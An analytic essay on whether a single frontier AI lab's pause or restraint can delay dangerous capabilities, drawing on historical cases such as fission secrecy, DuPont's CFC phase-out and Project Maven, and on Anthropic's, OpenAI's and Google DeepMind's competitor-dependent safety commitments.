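Trump's adviser David Sacks thinks labs have too much influence over the rules. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Regulatory capture means rules serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, for example by imposing costs that only large firms can afford.

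The charge has some merit. Anthropic already has a 14-day waiting period. If Congress passed the 60-to-90-day one that Amodei wants, Anthropic would have to wait another 46 to 76 days per model, while a rival that doesn't wait at all would have to add the full 60 to 90. The law would therefore reduce the advantage that rivals gain from Anthropic's restraint. That would benefit Anthropic commercially, but reducing that advantage is also the reason to coordinate, so we can infer little from it about whether Anthropic's warnings are sincere.

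The laws that have passed don't look designed to keep small competitors out. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with very large amounts of compute. The evidence is better for a milder kind of capture, in which the industry as a whole weakens the rules. California legislators dropped audits, New York legislators dropped the ban on unreasonably risky models, the White House cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30, and the accord left companies to police themselves. Anthropic wanted stronger rules than some of its rivals did but didn't usually get them.

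The government's treatment of Anthropic is also evidence against the idea that Anthropic had captured it. Anthropic campaigned more openly for regulation than any other lab, yet it lost its military business and then had to take its best models off the market. Lobbying helped soften the June order, but the softer terms didn't protect anyone once officials were alarmed. Labs seem to have the most influence while a rule is being written and those in power feel little urgency.

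Even then, overriding a lab has drawbacks and legal limits. The June restrictions cut off the NSA's own security testers from Mythos, according to Defense One (2026). More than a hundred technology executives asked the administration to lift the ban, complaining that it had taken the best models away from defenders (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*). Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory licensing system unless an existing law or a new one from Congress authorized it. The Commerce Department avoided this problem by using export controls, which already existed but were designed to restrict foreign access.

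It is also easier for a government to stop a lab from selling something than to make it build something. Anthropic kept its two limits, and Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. He didn't need to compel Anthropic, because other labs were willing to supply the department. If Anthropic had been the only lab able to do the work, its refusal would have mattered far more, but the government would also have had a much stronger reason to compel it.

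## Cases from other technologies

When Anthropic refused the Defense Department's terms, other labs supplied the department instead. Scientists and companies in other fields have also held back, and the effects of their decisions have had years or decades to appear. But if an invention will arrive once the conditions for it are in place, refusing to work on it can do little more than change who gets the credit.

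### Discoveries that several people made at once

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* summarizes their conclusion: an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and it doesn't depend on any single inventor. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had 264 cases, and the psychologist Dean Simonton later found 1,434, as Li, Lin and Wu (2025) recount in *Is Science Inevitable?*

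*Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes Merton's hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", even those that seem to have had one author. He still thought that geniuses mattered, because each makes discoveries that a whole group of other scientists would otherwise have made later, and that losing a genius therefore slows science down without stopping it.

*The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (Lemley, 2011) gives several reasons why different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876. Inventors respond to the same demand and the same newly cheap parts. They usually take the next small step from the same existing technology, and physics allows only certain designs to work. Lemley also reports that 90 to 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against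 people who developed the invention independently rather than copying it.

Barnett and colleagues apply this idea to AI. They estimate from Nvidia's revenue that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. They accept that societies can restrain a technology when a substitute works nearly as well. The United States could nearly stop building nuclear power stations because it had coal and gas. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. Barnett and colleagues think AI is like nuclear weapons in this respect, since no alternative offers the same gains in productivity.

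### What the lists leave out

Lists of simultaneous discoveries show that several people can have the same idea, but not how often this happens, because nobody lists the ideas that only one person had. Critics also attacked Ogburn and Thomas for being vague about what counts as the same idea, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*. In IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011), John Howells and Ron Katznelson dispute Lemley's accounts of Edison, the Wright brothers and James Watt.

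Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* looks at studies that also count the ideas only one person had. In structural biology, teams deposit nearly all their results in a shared database, often before they publish, so researchers can see who was working on the same thing. More than one team had worked on the same or a closely related protein in only 2.9% of cases. A 1966 survey of scientists implies about a 2.5% chance that someone else will publish first on any given project. At the US patent office, disputes over who invented something first affected about 0.02% of applications.

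If someone abandons an idea and there is a 2.5% chance each year that another person publishes it, the chance of rediscovery reaches one half after about 27 years. Ideas that look important attract more people, and if their yearly chance is 10%, as Clancy supposes for illustration, the wait falls to between six and seven years. Clancy concludes that the main body of human knowledge would develop much the same without any one contributor, though its smaller branches might not. Frontier AI is at the crowded end of this range. For example, rivals released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

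Li and colleagues tried to test Merton's claim on 12,564 influential papers. They found many groups of papers that had each displaced the same earlier work, meaning that later scientists cited the newer papers instead. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because one paper in a group may have come years after another and built on it. Li and colleagues also say that funding and collaboration still affect how and when breakthroughs happen.

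Merton was more careful about inevitability than some of his followers. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he pointed out that we know who made a discovery, but rarely how many others tried and failed. He warned that if funders cut the number of people working on a problem, its solution "may become anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval". A leading AI lab can increase the number of people working on a problem by showing that a method works.

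Even if an invention is inevitable, its timing can matter a great deal. According to (Roughly) Daily, physicists had what they needed to make a maser, the forerunner of the laser, for decades before Charles Townes thought of putting the pieces together. OpenAI's two-year wait to train GPT-4 was much shorter, but it was several times longer than the usual gap between leading labs today. Barnett and colleagues observe that the Aztecs, after more than 10,000 years of separation from Europe, had cities, irrigation and money much like Spain's. But the Spaniards had steel, guns and ocean-going ships, and with the help of local allies and smallpox they conquered the Aztecs in a little over two years.

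Design choices can also last. In the early 1950s the US Navy chose to power its submarines with reactors cooled by ordinary water, and American companies scaled up the design for power stations. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that other designs might have been better but never overcame this head start. Reactors of this type still provide more than 80% of the world's nuclear capacity. Nuclear power would probably have arrived without the Navy, but perhaps in a different form.

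Critics of Barnett and colleagues take roughly this position, and none of them needs to show that one company could have prevented AI. Drago argues that people can speed up some technologies relative to others even if they can't stop progress. *Human agency at stake* accepts that automation is inevitable but argues that its results can diverge, because some people have much more power than others to shape them. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, agrees that technology largely determines what a society is like, but says the Mechanize essay barely argues for its other claim, that a highly automated world will be a good one.

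### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

Early in 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard realized that uranium might make a bomb possible. Scientists had just learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If the split released more neutrons, those could split further nuclei in a chain reaction. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris. According to his recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard proposed that physicists in Britain, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if they found that the split released neutrons.

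In March, Szilard and Walter Zinn ran the experiment at Columbia University on borrowed money. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, they found about two new neutrons for each one absorbed, and so did Enrico Fermi, on another floor of the same building, and Joliot's team in Paris. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to keep the results secret. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's decision. On 18 March, *Nature* published the Paris team's results, and Fermi saw no further point in secrecy.

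Szilard's group tried again with the help of the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. Leading American and British physicists agreed to stop publishing, but Joliot refused. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, says he apparently did so because one letter on the subject had already appeared in an American journal. In April, the Paris team published an estimate of how many neutrons each split released. Within days, two groups of German physicists wrote to their government about uranium's possibilities.

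At least three teams had found the neutrons within weeks of one another, so Szilard's silence would achieve nothing unless all of them kept quiet. Yet even a few months' delay might have mattered, because war broke out on 1 September, five and a half months after the first Paris paper. If Joliot had agreed and no one else had published, wartime censorship might then have kept the results from German physicists, although they could have made the same measurements themselves.

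Secrecy was more successful once the war had given scientists a common enemy. The historian Weart finds that physicists' self-censorship did not become fairly complete until more than a year after the failed attempt of 1939. In 1940, for example, Fermi discovered that graphite absorbed few enough neutrons for use in a reactor, and Columbia kept this quiet after another appeal from Szilard. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite that was probably impure and concluded that graphite wouldn't work. The Germans then relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Bothe's mistake may not have been decisive, though, because the army also thought pure graphite would cost too much.

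In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on fission. He inferred from this silence that the Americans must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of cheap and stable chemicals, in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont was the largest producer, with about half of the American market and a quarter of the world's output.

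| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their warning |
| June 1975 | DuPont promises in an advertisement to stop if reputable evidence shows a danger to health |
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most spray cans |
| Around 1980 | DuPont cuts back its search for substitutes as the threat of further regulation fades |
| May 1985 | British scientists report a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica |
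| September 1986 | DuPont comes out in favour of international limits |
| September 1987 | Countries sign the Montreal Protocol, which requires them to halve CFC use by the end of the century |
| 4 March 1988 | DuPont tells three senators that the evidence doesn't justify drastic cuts |
| 14 March 1988 | The US Senate approves the Protocol |
| 24 March 1988 | DuPont announces that it will phase out CFCs |
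| June 1990 | Governments agree to end production by 2000 |

DuPont supported a treaty on CFCs before there was one, but promised to stop making them only after governments had agreed to cut them by half. A scientific panel also reported on 15 March 1988 that ozone was disappearing faster than models had predicted, which gave the company a reason to change its mind within three weeks.

If DuPont had stopped alone, its customers could have bought CFCs elsewhere. World output would have fallen by

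DuPont's share × (1 − the fraction of its sales that rivals replaced).

At a 25% market share, output would have fallen by only 5% if rivals had replaced, say, 80% of the lost sales. The treaty aimed for a 50% cut. It also restricted trade with countries that didn't join, which made it harder for production to move abroad.

A treaty suited DuPont's business better than ending CFC production on its own would have. CFCs brought in roughly $600 million a year, only about 2% of its revenue. Its substitutes would cost more, so few customers would switch while cheap CFCs were still on sale. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont backed regulation partly because it expected to do well in the market for substitutes.

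DuPont still influenced the outcome. It announced its support for limits while European producers were resisting deep cuts, which made it easier for American negotiators to press for limits. Its March 1988 decision went further than the treaty required and helped persuade governments that a complete phase-out was practical. DuPont planned to stop production a year before the final legal deadline, but in 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked it to continue through 1995 so that people with older air conditioners could still get them serviced.

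### Google and Project Maven

Google found that withdrawing from a project doesn't stop it if the customer can find another supplier. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage using AI, and Google joined later that year. In spring 2018, after the press reported Google's role, thousands of its employees signed a protest letter and about a dozen resigned. Google announced on 1 June that it wouldn't renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. A week later it published principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons.

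The contract was worth about $15 million at first, although leaked emails suggested that the work could grow to $250 million a year. Several companies were willing to do it:

- Anduril, a young defence company, was working on Maven by March 2019.
- Palantir, a data-analysis company, had taken over much of the work by the end of 2019.
- Amazon and Microsoft had Maven contracts worth about $50 million between them, *Forbes* reported in 2021.

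In 2024, Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. The Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion the following year. Google was skilled at image recognition, so its departure may have delayed the project, but outsiders can't tell by how much because the work was largely secret.

Google was also far from dominant among the companies that could supply the military. The research firm Gartner estimated that Google had 4% of the market for rented computing infrastructure in 2018, compared with 48% for Amazon and 16% for Microsoft. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft followed Google's example, even though some of their employees also protested against government contracts.

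The protest did change Google's own behavior. The company dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract in October 2018, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new principles. But in February 2025, more than a year before its agreement with the Defense Department, Google removed its promise not to build AI for weapons. The promise had lasted less than seven years, during which Google's competitors had built up a large military business.

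### Facial recognition and the police

In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large technology companies stopped offering facial recognition to American police within four days. IBM left the general facial recognition business on 8 June. Amazon announced a one-year halt to police use of its Rekognition software on 10 June, and later extended it indefinitely. Microsoft said on 11 June that it would not sell the technology to police departments until there was a national law based on human rights.

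These companies were enormous, but none was a leading supplier to the police. Microsoft said it had no such customers in the United States. Police mostly bought from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI, which kept selling to them. Clearview, which had collected billions of photographs from the internet, said in August 2020 that more than 2,400 police agencies were using its software. In 2023 its chief executive said it had run nearly a million searches for American police.

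A company's share of the relevant market therefore matters more than its size. If the three companies together had 5% of police sales, a complete halt could have reduced police use by at most 5%, even if police departments didn't replace the products. But a department that lost access to Rekognition could choose among several other products, some designed for police work.

Congress did not pass the national law that Microsoft was waiting for. Some cities and states restricted police use of facial recognition, but San Francisco did so a year before the companies announced their changes, and Boston two weeks after. The same protests had put pressure on both legislators and companies, so it is hard to say whether the companies' example had any effect of its own.

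The companies could also define their promises narrowly. In 2023 IBM signed a £54.7 million contract to build a biometrics system for the British government that would include facial recognition. IBM said the contract was consistent with its 2020 commitment because the system was not for mass surveillance. It could argue this because the commitment was about "general-purpose" software.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

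Biologists had more success in 1974 because nearly everyone who could do the dangerous experiments agreed to stop. They had recently learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. In July, Paul Berg and ten colleagues, including several pioneers of the technique, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer.

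As far as anyone knows, no laboratory broke the moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments. It lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants.

This was a small community, and its members depended on one another. Stanley Cohen supplied other laboratories with a ring of DNA they needed for the work, and he asked them to promise in writing not to use it for hazardous experiments. Most of the scientists also relied on public grants and needed to publish their results, so they would have had trouble benefiting from a secret violation.

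There was also little money to be made yet. Genentech, the first major company to use the technique, opened only in 1976. The following year, researchers racing to clone the insulin gene at the University of California, San Francisco, used material that the National Institutes of Health hadn't yet approved. The rules stayed in place, but commercial competition had made them harder to follow.

The moratorium was therefore collective from the start. If Berg had stopped only his own experiments, as he had done with one in 1971, the other laboratories could have gone ahead. His 1971 decision did, however, help start the discussion that led to the letter.

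### Separating leaders from circumstances

These cases are well known because they were dramatic, so they have the same weakness as lists of simultaneous discoveries. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied more systematically whether national leaders affect economic growth. Growth often changes when a leader leaves office, but a bad economy can be why the leader left. Jones and Olken therefore looked only at leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy.

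They compared average growth in the years before and after 57 deaths since the Second World War. Growth jumps around anyway, so for each death they calculated

(growth after − growth before)² / (2σ²/T),

where σ is the usual variation in the country's growth from year to year and T is the number of years in each average. If leaders make no difference, this number should average about 1. Suppose that growth typically varies by four percentage points a year and each average covers five years. Chance alone would then produce a typical change of about 2.5 points. If changes after leaders' deaths are consistently larger than that, the leaders must have mattered.

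Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual economic growth. The effect was strongest in autocracies. They found no clear effect in democracies, where parliaments, courts and voters limit what a leader can do.

An equivalent study of AI would need dozens of developers that had suddenly stopped work for reasons unrelated to AI. Only a handful of frontier developers have existed, and none has stopped in this way. The US government suspended foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, but it did so because of the models' abilities, and Anthropic could continue its research.

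Researchers would also have to measure progress across the whole industry. Jones and Olken measured growth only in the dead leader's country, and a similar study of one company would show only whether its leaders control that company. The method also detects only differences between one leader and the next. If an equally careful lab replaced a careful one that closed, researchers would see no change, even if the caution the two labs shared was very important.

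The closest existing evidence comes from science. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely. Afterwards, the scientists' collaborators published less in those fields, while outsiders published about 8% more, often drew on different ideas, and took the fields in new directions.

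### Which conditions AI shares

CFCs had two kinds of substitute, which have opposite effects on restraint. If customers can get the same product from another supplier, one company's refusal to sell it achieves little. But if a safer product can do the same job, customers have less reason to look for another supplier, and governments can ban the dangerous product more easily.

| Case | Share held by those who stopped | Other suppliers | Safer alternative | Could others check compliance? | Did law follow? |
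|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Several leading teams, but not Paris | Yes | None | Only if someone published | Yes, wartime secrecy |
| CFCs, 1988 | About 25% of world output | Yes | New chemicals, within a few years | Fairly easily, at a small number of plants | A treaty came first, and stricter limits followed |
| Project Maven, 2018 | One contractor | Yes | Human analysts, but slower | Partly, because the work was secret | No |
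| Facial recognition, 2020 | A small part of police sales | Yes | Older police methods | Partly, through contracts | Only in some cities and states |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Nearly all capable laboratories | Few | Less risky experiments | Fairly easily, through grants and papers | Yes, as conditions on grants |

In market share, a frontier developer is closer to DuPont than to Google in the Maven case. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute was about half of DuPont's share of CFCs, though OpenAI's share of the most capable models was larger. Most customers can also switch quickly to other suppliers.

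AI has no equivalent of DuPont's new chemicals. A model with safeguards may be a good replacement for one without them if the customer wants help with accounts or ordinary programming, which gives labs some room to restrict dangerous uses. It is a poor replacement if the customer wants the dangerous ability itself, as with hacking. A company that stops improving its models also has no known way to offer everything a more capable model would.

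Outsiders can easily see whether a lab is keeping a promise not to sell a model. They have much more trouble checking whether it has stopped training one or using it for research, and in this respect AI is more like nuclear physics in 1939. Evaluators inside the labs can help, as long as all the important labs let them in. AI also depends on chips from a few suppliers, who could in principle attach conditions to them, as Cohen did to his DNA. But Cohen was giving away research material, while chip companies would be risking some of the most profitable sales in the world.

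AI laws have so far followed company practice mostly where it was easy to copy, as with published safety frameworks. No law yet requires developers to slow down together. A developer that paused today would therefore be in much the same position as DuPont if it had stopped making CFCs in 1975, with competitors ready to take its customers and no treaty to restrain them.

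## What each weighting implies for a commitment made alone

A lab deciding whether to slow down has to guess what its rivals would do. It could be in DuPont's position in 1975 or in Paul Berg's in 1974, when nearly everyone who could have carried on agreed to stop. The formula for the length of a pause shows how much that guess matters.

### One promise under three weightings

Suppose the leading lab promises to stop for six months just before it reaches a dangerous capability. The pause delays the capability by min(p × 6, C + F) months, where p is the share of the pause that the lab doesn't make up, C is how many months a follower would need to catch up, and F is how many months followers slow down in response (negative if they speed up). People who disagree about what drives AI progress would put different numbers into the formula.

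| What mostly decides the date | p | C | F | Later arrival (months) | Lab's lead afterwards (months) | Promise this favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own choices | 1 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 | Unconditional |
| Rivals' reactions, and they slow down | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 | Conditional and verifiable |
| Rivals' reactions, and they speed up | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −5 | Conditional and verifiable |
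| Hardware | 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | About the lab's own safeguards and security |

If the lab's own choices decide the date, a planned six-month pause delays it by the full six months. Rivals would have to speed up by more than six months to shorten that delay. An unconditional promise works best, because a condition would only give the lab a reason not to stop. But no single lab is known to be far enough ahead of its closest rival for this case to apply.

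If rivals' reactions decide the date, the same promise gains six months if they slow down, two if they don't react, and one if they speed up. The lab then has more to gain from getting rivals to slow down than from extending its own pause, so a conditional promise makes sense, provided each side can check what the other is doing. If the follower speeds up, the lab also loses its lead and reaches the capability five months after the follower.

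Hardware can make p low because a lab that is waiting for chips has less to lose by stopping. Suppose it needs a data centre that won't open for another 5.4 months. It couldn't have finished before then anyway, so a six-month pause sets it back by only 0.6 months. Such a lab can do little about the date, but it still decides how safe its model is when the chips arrive and how well it protects the weights. (A low p doesn't prove that hardware is in control. Anthropic's six-week delay had a low p mainly because its other research continued.)

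Promises about safeguards and security are worth making under the other weightings too. If a rival stole the nearly finished model at the start of the pause, C would fall to about zero, and the pause would gain almost nothing however long it lasted.

A lab that can't tell which weighting is right might give each a one-third chance and think rivals equally likely to slow down or speed up. It could then expect a delay of about 3.4 months, with a one-in-six chance of ending up five months behind.

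### How Anthropic changed its promise

Anthropic's original policy treated safety as a matter of its own choices. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described that policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic called its promises conditional, and the condition was what its models could do. If a model passed a certain level, Anthropic would add stricter safeguards or stop, whatever its rivals did.

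When Anthropic (2026) replaced this policy in February 2026, it said the policy had partly worked. The promise had led it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it had put into use in May 2025 at a reasonable cost.

Anthropic had hoped that other companies and governments would act once a model crossed a threshold, but it often couldn't tell whether one had. Its models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time the results are in.

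Some of the strictest safeguards were more than any single company could achieve alone. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cited, security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. If Anthropic's models had become dangerous enough to require such security, the old promise could have forced it to stop for years. Anthropic could have avoided this by defining the highest levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but it thought that would defeat the purpose of the policy.

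Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) starts from a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if one paused while others trained and sold models without strong protections, the world could become less safe. The least careful developers would set the pace, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

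The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate research, it recommends that every developer make a strong case that even a leading state couldn't steal the weights and that even the developer's own chief executive couldn't misuse the model. Anthropic's own plans are more modest and include ambitious research on security, central records of all critical development work, and regular tests of how its models behave. The company also publishes goals for this work and grades its progress, but doesn't treat the goals as binding.

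In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. GovAI, an AI governance research group, is more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it won't follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

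A promise that a lab would drop under pressure gives people false confidence, so Anthropic was right to say what it would actually do. But breaking its own promise makes it harder for Anthropic to influence its rivals. In the race model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down only if the first lab's commitment convinces them, and Anthropic's rivals now know that it gave up its best-known commitment after two and a half years.

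### What Anthropic still promises

In an appendix to version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic makes three promises that depend on its competitors. That version took effect on 8 July and remains the current one on Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk | The promise ends if Anthropic no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
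| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make a strong case for safety | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay if necessary until it does | One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the promise |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Anthropic doesn't promise to delay |

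Anthropic considers a model highly capable if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost. It would also consider the threshold met if AI's contribution to research had plausibly doubled the pace of progress and seemed likely to speed it up further. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, so these promises no longer concern a distant future.

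Anthropic's promise for when it is ahead is close to the old one, but it lasts only as long as the lead. With a year's lead, Anthropic could keep to a six-month pause, but with a two-month lead it would be free to resume within about two months, or sooner if a follower sped up. This limit is sensible if the purpose is to delay a capability, because a pause longer than the lead would not delay it further.

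The table omits the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has close rivals and it would be hard to show that all of them are safe. SaferAI gave every lab it rated in 2025 a low score for managing risk. The appendix doesn't require a pause in that situation. But Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" one in other circumstances, as it clarified in version 3.1 in April, and its six-week delay in November seems to have been such a case. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei's warning that he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". So Anthropic was judging itself by its own standard, as a lab would if it thought it had more control over its safeguards than over its rivals.

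Anthropic may soon go further. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company is working on a policy framework for the speed of research, rather than the release of dangerous models.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also let their safeguards depend on what competitors do, but in different ways. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI can relax its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

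Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is vaguer. It recommends safeguards for the whole industry and warns that Google DeepMind's own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, but it doesn't list steps the company must take before doing less than the framework recommends.

OpenAI's clause gives outsiders the most to check, since OpenAI has to announce any change. But if the least careful lab has almost no protection against some danger, OpenAI could be more protective than that lab and still do very little. Anthropic's appendix instead obliges Anthropic to do more when its competitors behave well. It is also the only one of the three that calls for a lab to do more because it is ahead. None of the three clauses would make a lab stop if a close competitor carried on carelessly.

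### "If we stop, less careful developers set the pace"

This argument is the main reason labs give for not stopping alone. Amodei made a version of it in September 2026, when he wrote that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

- If one lab stops, its rivals will carry on.
- They will soon reach the same capabilities, so stopping gains little time.
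- They are less careful than the lab that stopped.
- A lab that has stopped can no longer do useful safety research or influence anyone.

If all four are true, a lab that stops alone probably makes the world less safe.

**If rivals are expected to carry on,** a lab's pause might still persuade them to stop. Pausing is a large sacrifice, so it shows more convincingly than any essay that people inside the lab think the danger is real. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the other side is serious. He would end the pause if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. He appears to have the United States as a whole in mind, but a lab could try something similar with its competitors.

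*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) gives a discouraging example. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands signed it, but no lab paused, since none could be confident that the others would. The letter is a weak test of a pause, however, because the signers gave up almost nothing. There have been few better tests. No lab is known to have followed OpenAI's pause in September 2026, and Anthropic announced its own delay only on 30 November, too recently to show how rivals will respond.

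If only one lab stops, its rivals will soon match its capabilities, though this may take longer than the current gap suggests because the lab will give them nothing new to copy. They could still copy other labs, and they could keep training on the outputs of the stopped lab's existing models unless it restricted access to them.

A lab has an interest in believing that its competitors are less careful, since that allows it to keep its revenue, staff and place at the frontier. Felstead notes that each lab may think it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. If three labs each believe they are the most careful, at least two of them are wrong. The difference in care may also be small, as it was between Anthropic and OpenAI in SaferAI's ratings.

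An interested party can still be right, and Anthropic can point to some evidence. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. Anthropic already recommends in its policy that third parties decide whether a developer's case for safety is good enough. It would help if they also judged a lab's claim that it needs to stay at the frontier.

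How much more careful than its rivals the lab must be to justify carrying on depends on how much time a pause would gain. Suppose each extra month lowers the chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point. If a pause would gain one month, the lab should carry on when losing its lead to a rival would raise that chance by more than half a point. If a pause would gain six months, the increase would have to be more than three points. The argument for carrying on is therefore strongest when rivals are close behind and won't respond to a pause, because the pause then gains little time and even a small difference in care outweighs it.

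A lab that pauses alone could keep some of its influence. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) argues that critics attack the least sensible kind of pause. In the version it defends, a lab stops capabilities research, or only its largest training runs, and moves the staff to safety and products. The lab decides for itself what counts as pausing, which is much less disruptive than adopting a negotiated definition, and resumes training if nobody follows. It would still have its models, researchers and customers. In 2022, Anthropic used the first Claude for safety research without selling it.

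This works better for a short pause than a long one. After a six-month pause, the lab would have lost some sales and relevance, but probably not its ability to do research. After a few years, it would be studying models much weaker than those its rivals were selling, and many of its customers would have left.

The argument from careless rivals is therefore a good reason for one lab not to stop indefinitely while close competitors continue. It is a much weaker reason to reject a short public pause that ends if nobody follows, and no reason for a lab to make its own models less safe.

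### Whether "someone else would do it" is an excuse

A lab might also say that it does no wrong by building a dangerous system if somebody else would have built it anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village of a hundred people and each eat one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next time, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say he harmed nobody, yet the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concluded that harms still count even when each is too small to notice.

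Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), considered a case closer to that of rival labs. Two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference, since he would have died anyway, but together they killed him. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. By this reasoning, several labs could share responsibility for a disaster even if each would have been replaced by the others.

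Labs usually argue instead that someone worse would do the work if they didn't. Bernard Williams described a chemist who is offered a job developing weapons and knows that a more enthusiastic rival will take it if he refuses. If the chemist really would slow the work down, taking the job would improve the outcome, and Parfit's case doesn't settle whether he should take it. Williams thought the chemist could still have good reason to refuse, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. In any case, a lab that makes this argument needs evidence that it is more careful than whoever would replace it, and showing that AI will arrive anyway doesn't provide that evidence.

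### Why a conditional promise needs proof

In a 2026 essay that Felstead discusses, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It would want several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to check that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

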